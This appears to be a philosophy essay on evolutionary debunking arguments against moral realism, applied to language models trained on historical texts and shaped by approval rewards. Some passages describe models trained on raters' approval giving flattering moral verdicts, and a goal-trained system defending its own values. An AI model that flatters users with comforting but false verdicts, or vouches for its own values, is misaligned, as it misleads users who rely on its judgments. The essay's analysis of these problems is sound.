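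Training models on different texts tests the influence premise as applied to training text, which is that a model's moral concepts depend on the text it learned from. It can't test for inflexibility, because nobody can change the moral facts and train the model again. Dependence on the text doesn't by itself discredit a model, just as dependence on a good textbook doesn't discredit a student. The debunker still needs the off-track premise, which a difference between two models doesn't establish.

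### The available models

A time-limited model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. One of the largest is Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which learned almost entirely from books in Harvard's library. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, University of Zurich) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with five different cut-off dates, which are listed on daily.dev.

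In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues cover a much longer period with a different method, further training Meta's Llama 3 models on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They count 18 models, a small and a large one for each of the nine centuries. Each comes in two versions, with and without training to follow instructions, so there are 36 sets of weights.

| Model | Number of weights | Training text | Latest text |
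|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| ProgressGym | 8 or 70 billion | Llama 3's modern text, then text from one century | A different century for each pair |

The ProgressGym models are not strictly time-limited, because they are built on Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. If the thirteenth-century model condemned slavery, nobody could tell whether it had learned this from medieval writers or from the internet.

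Most of these models learned mainly from English text, but there are also small Polish ones and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which was trained on pre-modern works in Classical Chinese. Models trained on other literary traditions are valuable here because English writers of 1850 and 1930 had much in common.

### What the models call right and wrong

The Polish models described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) were trained on text from before 1918 and reproduced the prejudices of their period. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of the two models tested wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The larger one wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented figures. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, so they show that the models can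 produce such text but not how often they do.

The best comparison of moral verdicts comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), although it was designed to test whether talking to a model of the past would weaken people's belief that morality has declined. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to chat with either Talkie (121 people) or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (119 people). Participants then predicted how their model would complete four sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support them both.

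Before and after this, participants rated how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the Talkie group, the average rating of people a hundred years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

These results are about the participants and don't show that people in 1930 cared less about kindness, or that either model's moral verdicts are correct. The evidence about the models comes from the preparation of the task, for which Yakura and colleagues wrote 12 unfinished sentences on subjects including contraception, the death penalty, spanking, abortion, interracial marriage and women in high office. They had each model complete every sentence 25 times and gave priority to its most common position. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the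 12.

If each sentence has one correct verdict, at most one model can be right about each of the ten on which they disagree. Even if both are right about the other two, at most 14 of their 24 verdicts (58 percent) are correct. That figure is an average for the pair, so a realist can hold that GPT-5.5 is right about all twelve and Talkie about only two.

Ten out of twelve is also too high as a measure of how much the models disagree about morality in general. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects and took four of the items from a list ranked by how far public opinion had moved. They would presumably have found much more agreement about betraying a friend. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they restricted it to two options.

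Some of the disagreement may be about facts rather than morality. In Talkie's answers, marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage", and spanking is justifiable because it prevents a child "from doing worse". Both reasons are claims about what happens to couples and children. Two people with the same concept of wrongness would judge spanking differently if only one of them thought it worked.

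### Threats to the comparison

Models meant to be trained only on text from before a cutoff date sometimes contain later information. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of journals that were catalogued under the year the series began.

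Luo and colleagues also asked several models about historical events. The chat version of Talkie showed real knowledge of 0.9 percent of the events after its cut-off, the highest rate among the models tested. But it showed such knowledge of only 53 percent of the earlier events, so the low figure is partly due to its limited knowledge of history. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also leak in and would be hard to detect, because they have no dates or names to identify them.

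Leaks of this kind make an old model more like a modern one, so they weaken any inference from agreement between the two. They do not weaken an inference from disagreement, because the disagreement would probably have been greater without the leaks.

A cut-off date also reveals little about the period a model represents. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 instances of Talkie what year it was and got a median answer of about 1860, as he reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* One answer named James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Talkie's disapproval of something is therefore weak evidence about what people thought in 1930 specifically. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls, from 1936 to 1969, and the two agreed on five of eight items, but coin tosses would do at least that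 well 36 percent of the time.

Tuning is a more serious problem. Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then rewarded answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly for following instructions. After this training, an earlier version answered in lists like those on modern websites. TypewriterLM is better protected from modern influence because Luo and colleagues allowed its sample answers to contain only words from a source passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

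The verdicts in the experiment have the reverse problem. Yakura and colleagues took them from GPT-5.5, which is a finished chatbot, and from a version of Talkie that they describe as having no instruction tuning. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of different text with the effect of the approval reward. A GPT-5.5 verdict in favor of contraception could reflect the views of modern writers or those of the raters.

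The models also differ in size, and a small model may give an odd verdict because it has misunderstood the question. Levine and colleagues built a better comparison, a twin of Talkie that has the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on modern web text. The twins perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic, although the modern one does better on knowledge questions. Scanning errors account for part of the remaining gap. In one test, training on raw machine transcriptions of old books was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Yakura and colleagues suggest using the twin in future experiments.

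Chatting with a model may be a poor way to find out what it learned. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote the 866 questions in *Chronologic* from texts dated 1831 to 1930. They first compared the probabilities that models gave to authentic answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie did better than every other model they could test this way, including its modern twin. But it did far worse than recent commercial models when the models wrote their own answers. For example, it scored 33 out of 100 at writing passages to fit a historical context, compared with 71 for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers comparing moral concepts should therefore examine a model's probabilities or internal patterns as well as its conversation.

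In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau objects more generally that these models represent the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation determine what survives. When Breen asked 70 instances of Talkie to describe themselves, the speakers they described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and included physicians and journalists. Poibeau distinguishes claims about texts, about the discourse of a period, and about what its people believed, each of which needs more support than the one before.

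This objection does little to weaken the argument about trained concepts, because the influence premise for models concerns the text they learned from, so a claim about texts is enough. The objection is much stronger if a debunker uses Talkie to argue that *we* would have believed otherwise in another century. That is a claim about people, and a kitchen maid in 1880, for example, may have disagreed with everything in the archive about the duties of servants.

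### What agreement and disagreement would mean

If researchers solved all these problems and the models still disagreed, this would confirm that the models' moral verdicts depend heavily on their training texts. If moral realism is true, some of those verdicts would also have to be false. A debunker could then borrow Koon's comparison with a roulette wheel to argue that a process producing so many conflicting moralities is unreliable. The realist can answer that some texts are better sources than others. A model trained on medical books from 1800 would recommend bleeding for a fever, but we don't conclude from this that medicine has no way of finding the truth. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because we can check treatments by watching what happens to patients, and the debunker will ask what the equivalent check is for morality.

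If models trained on very different texts agreed in their moral verdicts, this would answer the contingency challenge, at least across the range of texts tested. It would also suggest that the shared verdicts, if true, are safe, since a model could not easily have reached others. But it would not answer the inflexibility challenge, because a bias shared by all the writers would produce agreement just as reliably as a moral truth they had all noticed.

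The models might also disagree at first and then converge as they consider objections and work through the consequences of their views. The participants who talked to Talkie sometimes pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently. Yakura and colleagues did not measure whether such challenges changed its verdicts. A model can remove this inconsistency by giving up either its judgments about groups or equality. If models from many different starting points nearly always kept equality, the realist could say that something other than their training text had determined where they ended up.

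Agreement after reflection among models trained on different texts would be the most encouraging result for the realist, but it could have other explanations. A modern questioner may push every model in the same direction. Chat models tested under pressure changed their moral answers towards the supposedly correct one about as often as away from it, so researchers would need to include equally forceful objections from the other side. The models may also reach similar conclusions because they learned the same premises from human writers. A constructivist would expect such agreement without any moral facts independent of our attitudes. Disagreement that survived long and careful reflection would be harder for the realist to explain, particularly if the models had no factual disagreements left.

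### A better test

Text from 1850 describes different medicine, laws and machines than modern text does, and it also expresses different moral opinions, so comparing models trained on each varies many things at once. A better experiment would vary the moral content of the text and hold its factual content fixed.

Researchers could write three versions of a large collection of factual accounts, such as an inspector's report on a mill where nine-year-olds work twelve hours a day. The inspector condemns the arrangement in one version, praises it as good for the children's characters in another, and gives no verdict in the third. The hours, wages and injuries are the same in all three. Kumar and colleagues similarly wrote conflicting accounts of people's motives around the same scenarios, but they gave these to a model that had already been through ordinary training. In this experiment, researchers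 would train a new network on each version, with the same design, the same amount of computation and no approval reward.

They would then test the networks on cases absent from the text, such as children working in a mine. To measure how far the first two networks, A and B, differ, they could use

D = (1/n) × Σ |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|

Here n is the number of test cases, and p_A(i) and p_B(i) are the probabilities that the two networks give to "wrong" for case i. D is 0 if the networks always agree and 1 if they always give opposite verdicts with complete certainty. The researchers should also look for the internal patterns behind the verdicts, since the two networks might group the cases the same way but label the groups with opposite words.

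Questions about arithmetic and physics would serve as controls, with D measuring the difference in the probability of the correct answer. In an invented example, D is 0.60 for moral cases and 0.05 for arithmetic, while two networks trained on the same text from different random starting weights differ by 0.04. The difference in arithmetic is barely larger than chance variation, so the researchers can be fairly confident that they changed the moral content and little else. If the networks also disagreed about the boiling point of water, the editing must have altered some facts.

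A high D for moral cases would still be unsurprising, because the researchers changed the moral claims in the text and left its arithmetic alone. As a second control, another version of the collection could have writers claim that three sevens make 24 or that water boils at 60 degrees, as often as the mill inspectors gave reversed verdicts. The shopkeepers' bills and the instructions for steam engines would stay correct. If a network adopted the reversed verdicts but rejected the false sums, which conflict with so much of the other text, then moral concepts would depend on stated opinion to an unusual degree. If it adopted both, the experiment would show only that networks learn the claims in their training text.

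The version without verdicts may be the most informative. Researchers could train a network on it, teach the network the word "wrong" with a few dozen uncontroversial examples, and see how it classifies child labour. If it groups child labour with assault and theft, the factual descriptions alone must contain much of the information needed to learn the concept. A naturalist who thinks wrongness consists largely in suffering would welcome this result. The debunker could reply that the researchers chose the examples and that others would have taught the network a different grouping, so the experiment should include several sets of examples.

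Separating moral from factual content completely would be difficult. Words such as "murder" and "cruel" describe and condemn at the same time. Moral opinions also cause events, so if nobody in the text ever condemns slavery, Parliament's decision to abolish it is left unexplained. Yakura and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a different proposal, to train two copies of a 1930 model on later text and omit the Second World War from the text given to one of them. Researchers would have to write much of that copy's text themselves, since nearly everything from the period refers to the war. The mill experiment would work best with small networks and artificial text, so its results would be less certain to hold for commercial models.

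### One species wrote all the text

Even a perfect version of this experiment would vary moral opinions only within the range that humans can imagine, whereas Darwin's case requires a different biology. Every archive, whether English, Polish or Chinese, was written by members of one species who grew up slowly, depended on their parents and lived in groups.

Researchers could write newspapers and sermons for an imagined society of creatures that evolved like hive bees, then train a model on them. The model's outputs would probably endorse killing one's brothers, which would confirm that training text shapes the moral judgments a model produces. But the result would provide no evidence that such creatures would really write these sermons, because humans who had read Darwin would have made them up.

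This limits what a realist can learn from agreement among models trained on human text. Suppose every such model, whatever the century and language of its training text, produced the judgment that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. That is one of the six widespread judgments that Street attributes to natural selection, so her theory also predicts this agreement.

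## Third-factor explanations and whether they carry over

A realist can accept that natural selection explains why people everywhere put their own children first, and still argue that they are roughly right to do so. One way is to give a third-factor explanation, in which one further fact explains both why a moral claim is true and why we came to believe it. Similarly, falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's needle and leads to storms, so the needle is a good guide to storms even though neither causes the other. Our moral beliefs could then be accurate for a reason other than luck, even if moral facts have no effects at all.

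Street thought that selection must either have tracked independent moral truths or have been a distorting influence. A third factor would be another possibility, which *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* describes as selection *of* reliable moral dispositions rather than selection *for* their reliability. Similarly, a child's toy might let green balls through because they are small, not because they are green.

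### Survival, pleasure and rights

David Enoch gave the best-known third-factor explanation in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He holds that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. If so, selection pushed our beliefs in roughly the right direction, because it favoured beliefs that promote survival. The claim that survival is good is his bridge principle, the moral premise a third-factor explanation relies on.

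In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) give an example of a third-factor explanation before criticising the approach. Feeding children keeps them alive, and survival is good, so feeding one's children is good. It could not easily have failed to be good, because food would keep children alive in any circumstances much like ours. People who believe that feeding their children is good tend to feed them, and the children live to have children of their own, so we could not easily have lacked the belief either. The belief is therefore safe. The third factor is that feeding children keeps them alive, and no moral fact causes anything in this explanation.

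Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from a different principle, that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Selection got our ancestors to pursue food, sex and their children's welfare partly by making these things pleasant, and people tend to value what they enjoy. If pleasure is good, then by making something pleasant, selection both made it good and led us to value it. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase he takes from Enoch.

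Skarsaune's account leaves out some of the tendencies on Street's list, namely returning favours and injuries, admiring altruists, and favouring one's own group. He thinks these influence our considered beliefs less than pleasure and pain do. Returning ill for ill is contrary to Christian ethics, Nietzsche didn't admire altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouring the in-group, but hardly anyone manages to stop believing that it is bad to starve.

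Skarsaune also argues that if his principle is false, we have no reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to prefer root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic. A great many of our beliefs about value would then be false on any theory of value, so it is no objection to realism that realists must say, "If pain isn't bad, we are badly mistaken."

Street objects that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's dislike of it. Skarsaune answers that realists claim only that value does not depend on what we *judge* to be good or bad. An animal with no concept of badness can still dislike a sensation, and on his view that sensation is bad for the animal.

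Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* describes the third factor as evolved cognitive faculties, such as reason. If rights exist, any creature with these faculties has rights, and the same faculties lead us to believe that we have them. A creature able to believe that it has rights would therefore be correct. The explanation doesn't cover cruelty to fish or generosity, so it would vindicate only part of morality even if it succeeded.

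### The witch's dart

In Joe Carlsmith's story of Rosie the robot, the witch's dart is a third factor that clearly works. It determined both the gas specified in the envelope and the gas Rosie favours, so if it had hit oxygen instead of helium, both would have been oxygen.

Carlsmith thinks Enoch's explanation lacks what makes the witch explanation work. The witch acted on the envelope, but nothing in our evolutionary history acted on the basic moral facts. The fact that feeding children keeps them alive can explain why feeding them is good, but only if survival is good, and no further fact explains both why survival is good and why we think it is. Carlsmith compares Enoch to a version of Rosie whose story has no witch and who tells her maker not to worry because the envelope does in fact favour helium.

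Enoch admits that his account leaves a coincidence, but he thinks realists can accept it. The account replaces many coincidences with one. Suppose that 20 moral beliefs each had an independent 50 percent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true would be about one in a million. If all 20 follow from a single principle with a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 50 percent.

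The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that this only moves the coincidence elsewhere. The 50 percent figure is also too high. If the basic moral truth could, for all we know, have favoured survival, helium or any of countless other things, then it is very unlikely to match whatever evolution happened to promote, even though that match is only one coincidence, as it was in Rosie's case.

Even if the principle is true, it only puts our beliefs in roughly the right area. We would then have to reach the exact truth by reflection, which Carlsmith doubts we could do. If the envelope favours oxygen, a robot devoted to helium is remarkably close to the truth, but making her feelings more consistent will not lead her to oxygen.

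### Whether realists may use the principle

One objection is that the bridge principle is itself one of the beliefs the debunker challenges. Selection would have led us to think survival good whether or not it is. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, Korman and Locke remark that defenders of third factors seem to beg the question quite openly. In *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?*, Morton discusses a rule that would exclude such replies by barring anyone from using a certain kind of substantive moral claim to answer the debunker.

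Realists reply that we can't show that any faculty is reliable without using it. Vavova makes much the same complaint about the demand for independent evidence. Korman and Locke (2020) accept this reply and add that a rule against relying on disputed claims would let a sceptic bar us from relying on any belief by disputing it. They conclude that we may trust our moral intuitions by default, as we trust memory, until something defeats them.

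But they think that learning where a belief came from can undermine it even if the belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. In their main example, Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and believes that a proton caused it. He believes this because some Martians convinced him of their superior intellect and told him that protons cause such streaks. The Martians had done no physics. They liked the sound of the word "proton", and given the laws of Martian psychology, they could not easily have said anything else. Jack's belief is safe because protons really do cause such streaks, but they think he should still give it up when he finds out where it came from.

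Adding a third factor doesn't help Jack. Suppose he learns, in some ordinary way, that someone has just fired a proton through the chamber, and concludes without looking that there is a streak. He is right, and the proton explains both the streak and his belief. But he still isn't justified in believing it, because he relied on what the Martians told him. Similarly, Korman and Locke argue, realists who concede that moral facts have nothing to do with their moral beliefs are no longer entitled to use the bridge principle.

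This relies on their principle that you should give up a belief if you think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts in its domain. The principle refers to facts in the domain, rather than the particular fact you believe, to allow for inferences such as the one from fire to smoke. If you see a fire in the hearth, you may infer that smoke is coming out of the chimney. That smoke didn't cause your belief, but earlier facts about smoke and chimneys did.

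Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, asks what a domain is. Scientists believe that the sun will burn out in five billion years, but no fact about the distant future explains that belief. If the distant future is a domain, and a belief should be given up when even one of its domains contains no facts that explain it, scientists should give this belief up. We could instead say that a belief should be given up only when none of its domains contains facts that explain it. Scientists could then keep their belief, because it also belongs to the physical domain, and physical facts explain it.

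On that more lenient reading, moral beliefs may survive too. In Killoren's example, a hoodlum sets fire to a cat. The cat's pain makes the act wrong and also causes an onlooker to believe that it is wrong. Ethics studies both what is wrong and what makes it wrong, so the cat's pain belongs to the same domain as the wrongness. The onlooker's belief is therefore explained by a fact in that domain. Killoren calls this view moral occasionalism. It is also a third-factor explanation, but it relies on what prompts a moral belief at the time rather than on what happened to our ancestors.

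The lenient reading seems too lenient, however, because Rosie could use it. If the standard in the envelope favours helium, the helium in a balloon makes it good by that standard and also causes Rosie to feel that it is good. The helium and the balloon's goodness are then as closely related as the cat's pain and the wrongness of burning it. The rule would excuse Rosie if she happened to be right, but that doesn't help her, because she can't tell whether she is. Killoren doesn't argue that moral occasionalism is true, and he allows that it might be open to a debunking argument of its own.

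### Pills, books and fuel gauges

*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (Klenk 2017) examines another defense of the bridge principle, suggested by Andrew Moon. In Moon's example, a pill ruins the thinking of 95 percent of the people who take it, but before you take it, a trustworthy scientist tells you that you are one of the 5 percent who are immune. Moon thinks you can still trust your mind afterwards, even though you need it to remember what the scientist said. Perhaps a bridge principle could protect our moral sense in the same way.

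Klenk replies by imagining Anton, who is immune, and Bert, who is not. Bert vividly remembers a scientist telling him that he was immune, but this never happened. Neither man can tell which of the two he is. Anton's memory therefore justifies him in trusting himself only if justification can depend on facts he is unaware of. Even if it can, Klenk argues, the moral case is worse than the pill case. The scientist had not taken the pill, whereas evolution shaped everybody's moral sense, and nobody received any assurance before evolution started.

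Carlsmith thinks vindicating our eyesight also differs from vindicating our moral sense. Once we trust our eyes, we can find out how light reaches them and why animals that saw well did better. The realist who trusts the bridge principle learns only that things turned out well. Selim Berker doubts that the extra detail helps. He imagines a history book of unknown origin that contains a story that people checked such books and destroyed the unreliable ones. The story would give us no reason to believe the book.

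Carlsmith answers with a second book, which says that a monkey produced it by jumping on a king's pens and that it is accurate by a strange coincidence. This story gives us a reason to distrust the book, whereas the first book's story may only fail to give us a reason to trust it. The second book is the better comparison for realists who think that moral facts have no effects. Besides being unable to prove that their moral sense is reliable, they have an account of its origins that makes its reliability surprising.

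Other critics say that third-factor explanations are a kind of bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel's standard example is a driver who has never tested whether her fuel gauge is accurate. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right again. After a month, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Her method is worthless because a broken gauge would have passed the same test. The realist may answer that our moral beliefs could have failed their test, for example if we had believed that survival was bad. But natural selection made that outcome very unlikely, whatever the moral facts are.

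Developers would make the driver's mistake if they used one copy of a language model to grade another copy's moral verdicts. The grader would mark most of them correct whether or not the moral concept the two copies share is a good one.

### Approval in place of survival

Training can provide a counterpart to the witch. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot may not give advice on picking locks, writes this into its usage policy, and trains the chatbot to refuse. The company's decision explains both what the policy forbids and what the chatbot classifies as forbidden, so the chatbot's classifications are good evidence about the policy. But the company can't make an act wrong, in the realist's sense, by writing that it is wrong, so for a trained *moral* concept the realist needs a bridge principle that connects whatever shaped the concept to the moral facts.

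For the approval reward, the corresponding principle might be that what people approve of is at least somewhat good, which is about as plausible as Enoch's principle. People generally approve of feeding the hungry and disapprove of torture. Training pushed the model towards what people approve of, so its moral concepts would seem to be roughly accurate.

This argument conflates approval of an act with approval of an answer about the act. Raters score answers. They may prefer the answer that the man who refused to visit his sick father did nothing wrong, because it will comfort him. Comforting him may well be somewhat good. If so, *giving* the answer was somewhat good, but that doesn't make the answer true.

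Enoch's version doesn't have this gap. Selection favoured beliefs that treat survival as good, and his bridge principle is that survival is good, so if the principle is true, the beliefs tend to be true as well. The approval reward favours verdicts that people like. Those verdicts may be about a sick father or a stolen car, and they needn't treat approval as good.

The realist could close the gap with a different principle, that the verdicts people approve of are usually true. But this is the claim that raters are reliable, which the debunker disputes. The principle also fails for flattering verdicts, such as those that clear both parties to a quarrel.

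Rewarding welfare instead of approval helps only partly. Suppose developers reward answers that turn out to benefit the user, and the bridge principle is that what benefits people is at least somewhat good. The flattering verdict may then lose its advantage, since the man feels better tonight but may regret his decision for years. But a false verdict can also benefit someone. A woman who can't forgive herself for something cruel she did at school might be better off believing that it wasn't wrong. Rewarding welfare would make a model's answers do more good, but it would also teach the model to tell her that what she did wasn't wrong.

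A third-factor explanation based on approval works better when raters prefer an answer because it agrees with their view of the act. The realist can then say that people tend to disapprove of acts that cause suffering, and that suffering is bad. But the bridge principle here is about suffering, so the explanation shows why the raters' beliefs are accurate and adds only that the model learned those beliefs through their approval.

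Skarsaune's version is even harder to apply directly to training. On his account, selection both made things pleasant and led us to value them. Training changes how a model classifies things, but it doesn't make food or friendship pleasant for the model. Even if a reward were pleasant for a model, his principle would imply only that the reward was good for it, which would not help show that the model was right about cruelty to cats.

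His argument about what follows if the principle is false does carry over. If pain isn't bad, language models are seriously mistaken, but so are the people who built them. This is somewhat useful to a realist, who is only trying to show that realism doesn't lead to scepticism. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot, because the fact that people would share the chatbot's mistake is no reason to expect the chatbot to be right.

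Wielenberg's version seems to require that the model have the relevant faculties. A one-line program can display the sentence "I have rights" without having any rights. Arguably, a language model must have those faculties if it really *believes* that it has rights, but a model trained on human text would write the sentence with or without them, because people wrote it so often. The sentence is therefore hardly any evidence of the faculties, and we would have to look for them in some other way.

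### Borrowing the human explanation

The prediction objective has no useful bridge principle of its own. It rewards accurate prediction, which is perhaps at least somewhat good. But a model's concepts of cruelty and fairness aren't about prediction, so the goodness of accurate prediction doesn't bear on whether those concepts are accurate.

The realist can instead extend the human explanation by one link, without a new bridge principle. Given that survival is good, the fact that food keeps children alive explains why feeding them is good. The same fact explains why people believe this, and their belief explains why they write it. Their writing in turn explains why a model that predicts it groups neglecting a child with other wrongs. The extra link can still reduce accuracy, as in the earlier worked example, where copying errors lowered it from 80 to 74 percent.

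The human explanation works best for beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that starvation and injury are bad. A model can learn these from almost any text. A slaveholding planter and a Quaker who opposed slavery would have agreed that a starving child should be fed, so it hardly matters which of them the model imitates. They disagreed about whose suffering counted and how much, and neither Enoch's principle nor Skarsaune's settles that. The borrowed explanation therefore gives the least support to a model's concepts on disputed moral questions, where people are most likely to want its advice.

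We can apply Wielenberg's explanation to *human* rights in the same way. If reason gives people rights and also leads them to believe and write that they have them, a model can learn from their writing that they do. But for centuries people who were sure of their own rights denied that slaves had any. Reason evidently doesn't always lead people who claim rights for themselves to recognise other people's, so the text a model learns from also contains these denials.

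Killoren's explanation may be the easiest to extend to AI models. Suppose a model reads an accurate report of the cat being burned. If the realist is right about pain, the cat's pain makes the act wrong. Through the report, that pain also activates the model's pattern for cruelty. The explanation doesn't depend on what most people wrote about such acts, as long as training left the model with a pattern that responds to pain.

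Researchers can test whether a model's learned pattern for wrongness responds to the pain in a report of someone hurting a cat. They could change the report so that the cat is a stuffed toy, which should weaken the pattern, or describe the pain without words such as "screamed", which should not. If the pattern responds to the words but not to the pain, the third-factor explanation fails for that model. These experiments can't show that the pain makes the act wrong, but they can often show what a trained concept responds to, whereas Street's critics and defenders have to argue about what probably shaped our ancestors' beliefs.

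The charge of circularity also has less force for models. People who vindicate their own moral sense take the bridge principle from that same moral sense, but someone assessing a chatbot can take the principle that pain is bad from her own convictions, which the chatbot's training didn't produce. She is like the scientist who never took the pill. A developer can also settle on the principle before training starts, so both differences Klenk found between morality and the pill disappear.

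But all this supports the woman's confidence in the chatbot, not the chatbot's own claims to be reliable. If its training text contained many statements that its training was sound, it would repeat them whether or not they were true, much as Bert remembers a scientist he never met. And if Street is right about human beings, the woman's own moral beliefs are open to a similar debunking argument.

### A system trained to make helium

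Suppose engineers reward a system for every litre of helium it extracts, and it comes to classify whatever produces helium as good. Someone could defend its values by arguing that helium is at least somewhat good and that training led the system to favour what produces helium, so its values are roughly correct.

This has the same form as Enoch's argument, and it fits the helium system better than it fits a chatbot. The system's values favour what training rewarded, just as our belief that survival is good favours what evolution selected for, so the verdicts that training rewarded are also the true ones. The defender can adapt the other versions too. Following Skarsaune, he can say that if helium is good, training improved the system's values, and if it isn't, they are mostly false, as anyone would expect. Following Wielenberg, he can say that the ability to extract helium guarantees rights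 and also leads the system to believe that it has them.

The realist can fairly reply that these arguments fail because helium isn't good and the ability to extract it doesn't give anyone rights. A false premise in one argument doesn't discredit another argument of the same form whose premises are true. A colour-blind man might use his mistaken beliefs about colour to conclude that his eyes are reliable, but people with normal vision can still trust theirs. The helium system therefore doesn't show that Enoch's explanation is false.

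A system's third-factor explanation of its own values is not evidence that those values are right. A system trained towards almost any goal could defend its values in this way, whether they were right or wrong, so the defence should not change our confidence in them. For example, a chatbot's fluent third-factor defence of its moral concepts gives users no reason to trust those concepts.

A person comparing the two systems is better placed to judge their values than either system is. She can accept the chatbot's concept of cruelty because pain is bad, and reject the helium system's values because helium is worthless in itself. The third-factor explanations that carry over are therefore Killoren's and the borrowed ones, which are based on survival, pain or human rights. The direct appeal to approval fails, and Wielenberg's argument can't establish that a model has rights of its own until someone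 shows that it has the required faculties.

A realist who borrows the human third-factor explanation for a model needs evidence that the model's concept responds to the third factor, and must still defend the human bridge principle against Street. Korman and Locke's objection is the most serious threat to that defence, because a realist who concedes that moral facts have nothing to do with human moral beliefs can't fix that by adding a model that learned from those beliefs. Someone who already believes, with good reason, that pain is bad can use the borrowed explanation to extend her trust to a model, but it won't help someone who doubts that human moral beliefs are reliable.

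## Replies from naturalism, constructivism and independent reasoning

An explanation that assumes a human moral belief won't reassure someone who doubts that such beliefs are reliable. Naturalists answer that wrongness is a natural property with effects, so it could have influenced selection or training. Constructivists accept that selection gave us our values but deny that this makes them inaccurate. Other philosophers think we can use reasoning to get beyond whatever selection gave us.

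### Moral facts with effects

The Cornell realists, who include Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and David Brink, think moral facts help explain ordinary events. Sturgeon, for example, claims that the oppressiveness of American slavery helped cause the movement against it. They think we can say such things without first defining wrongness in natural terms, just as a doctor can explain a man's tiredness by his poor health without being able to say exactly what health is.

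If moral naturalists are right that wrongness has effects, a language model can learn about wrongness from records of those effects. A slave trader's ledger, for example, would be useful evidence even if the trader's moral opinions were worthless.

Street grants that if evaluative facts are ordinary natural facts, selection could have equipped us to notice them, as it did fires and cliffs. But we would still have to find out which natural facts they are. Sturgeon and Brink say we do this through moral theory, by starting from the judgments we are surest of, such as that Hitler was depraved, and bringing them into line with our other judgments and with science. Street points out that natural selection shaped the judgments we start from, so her dilemma applies again. If selection had nothing to do with which natural property is the moral one, we may have been tracking the wrong property. If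 it favoured ancestors who knew which property it was, the naturalist has to explain how such esoteric knowledge helped them reproduce.

The naturalist can reply that our ancestors didn't need to know which property wrongness is, just as they didn't need chemistry to find water. If wrongness is damage to cooperation, they only had to notice such damage. This seems right, but it depends entirely on that assumption about wrongness, and a naturalist who had picked the wrong property could give the same reply just as confidently. Morton (2019) argues that naturalists, unlike many other realists, can use moral claims to answer the debunker without begging the question, but this doesn't show that those claims are true.

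### Copp's society-centred theory

David Copp's theory specifies which natural property wrongness is. Eric Gampel quotes the definition in his review of Copp's 2007 book, *Morality in a Natural World*. Roughly, an act is wrong if the best system of standards for the society forbids it. The best system is the one that would do most to help the society meet its needs if people generally accepted it. These needs include physical safety, harmony among members and peace with neighbours.

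Suppose a village depends on one well. A rule against taking more than your share in a drought helps the village get through it, so the rule probably belongs in the best system, and breaking it is wrong. It would be wrong even if every villager approved, because their approval doesn't change how much water is in the well.

*Darwinism and Moral Realism* explains that Copp, in his 2008 reply to Street, accepts her adaptive link account and combines it with an amended claim about tracking. He agrees that moral judgments may have spread because they made people cooperate. But if wrongness depends on what a society needs, as Copp holds, judgments that made people cooperate also tended to be roughly true. This resembles a third-factor explanation, with Copp's theory as the bridge principle. He adds that societies whose members have true moral beliefs cope better and so can be expected to thrive.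 People who accept what their society teaches would then be using a fairly reliable method, even if they had never heard of Copp's theory.

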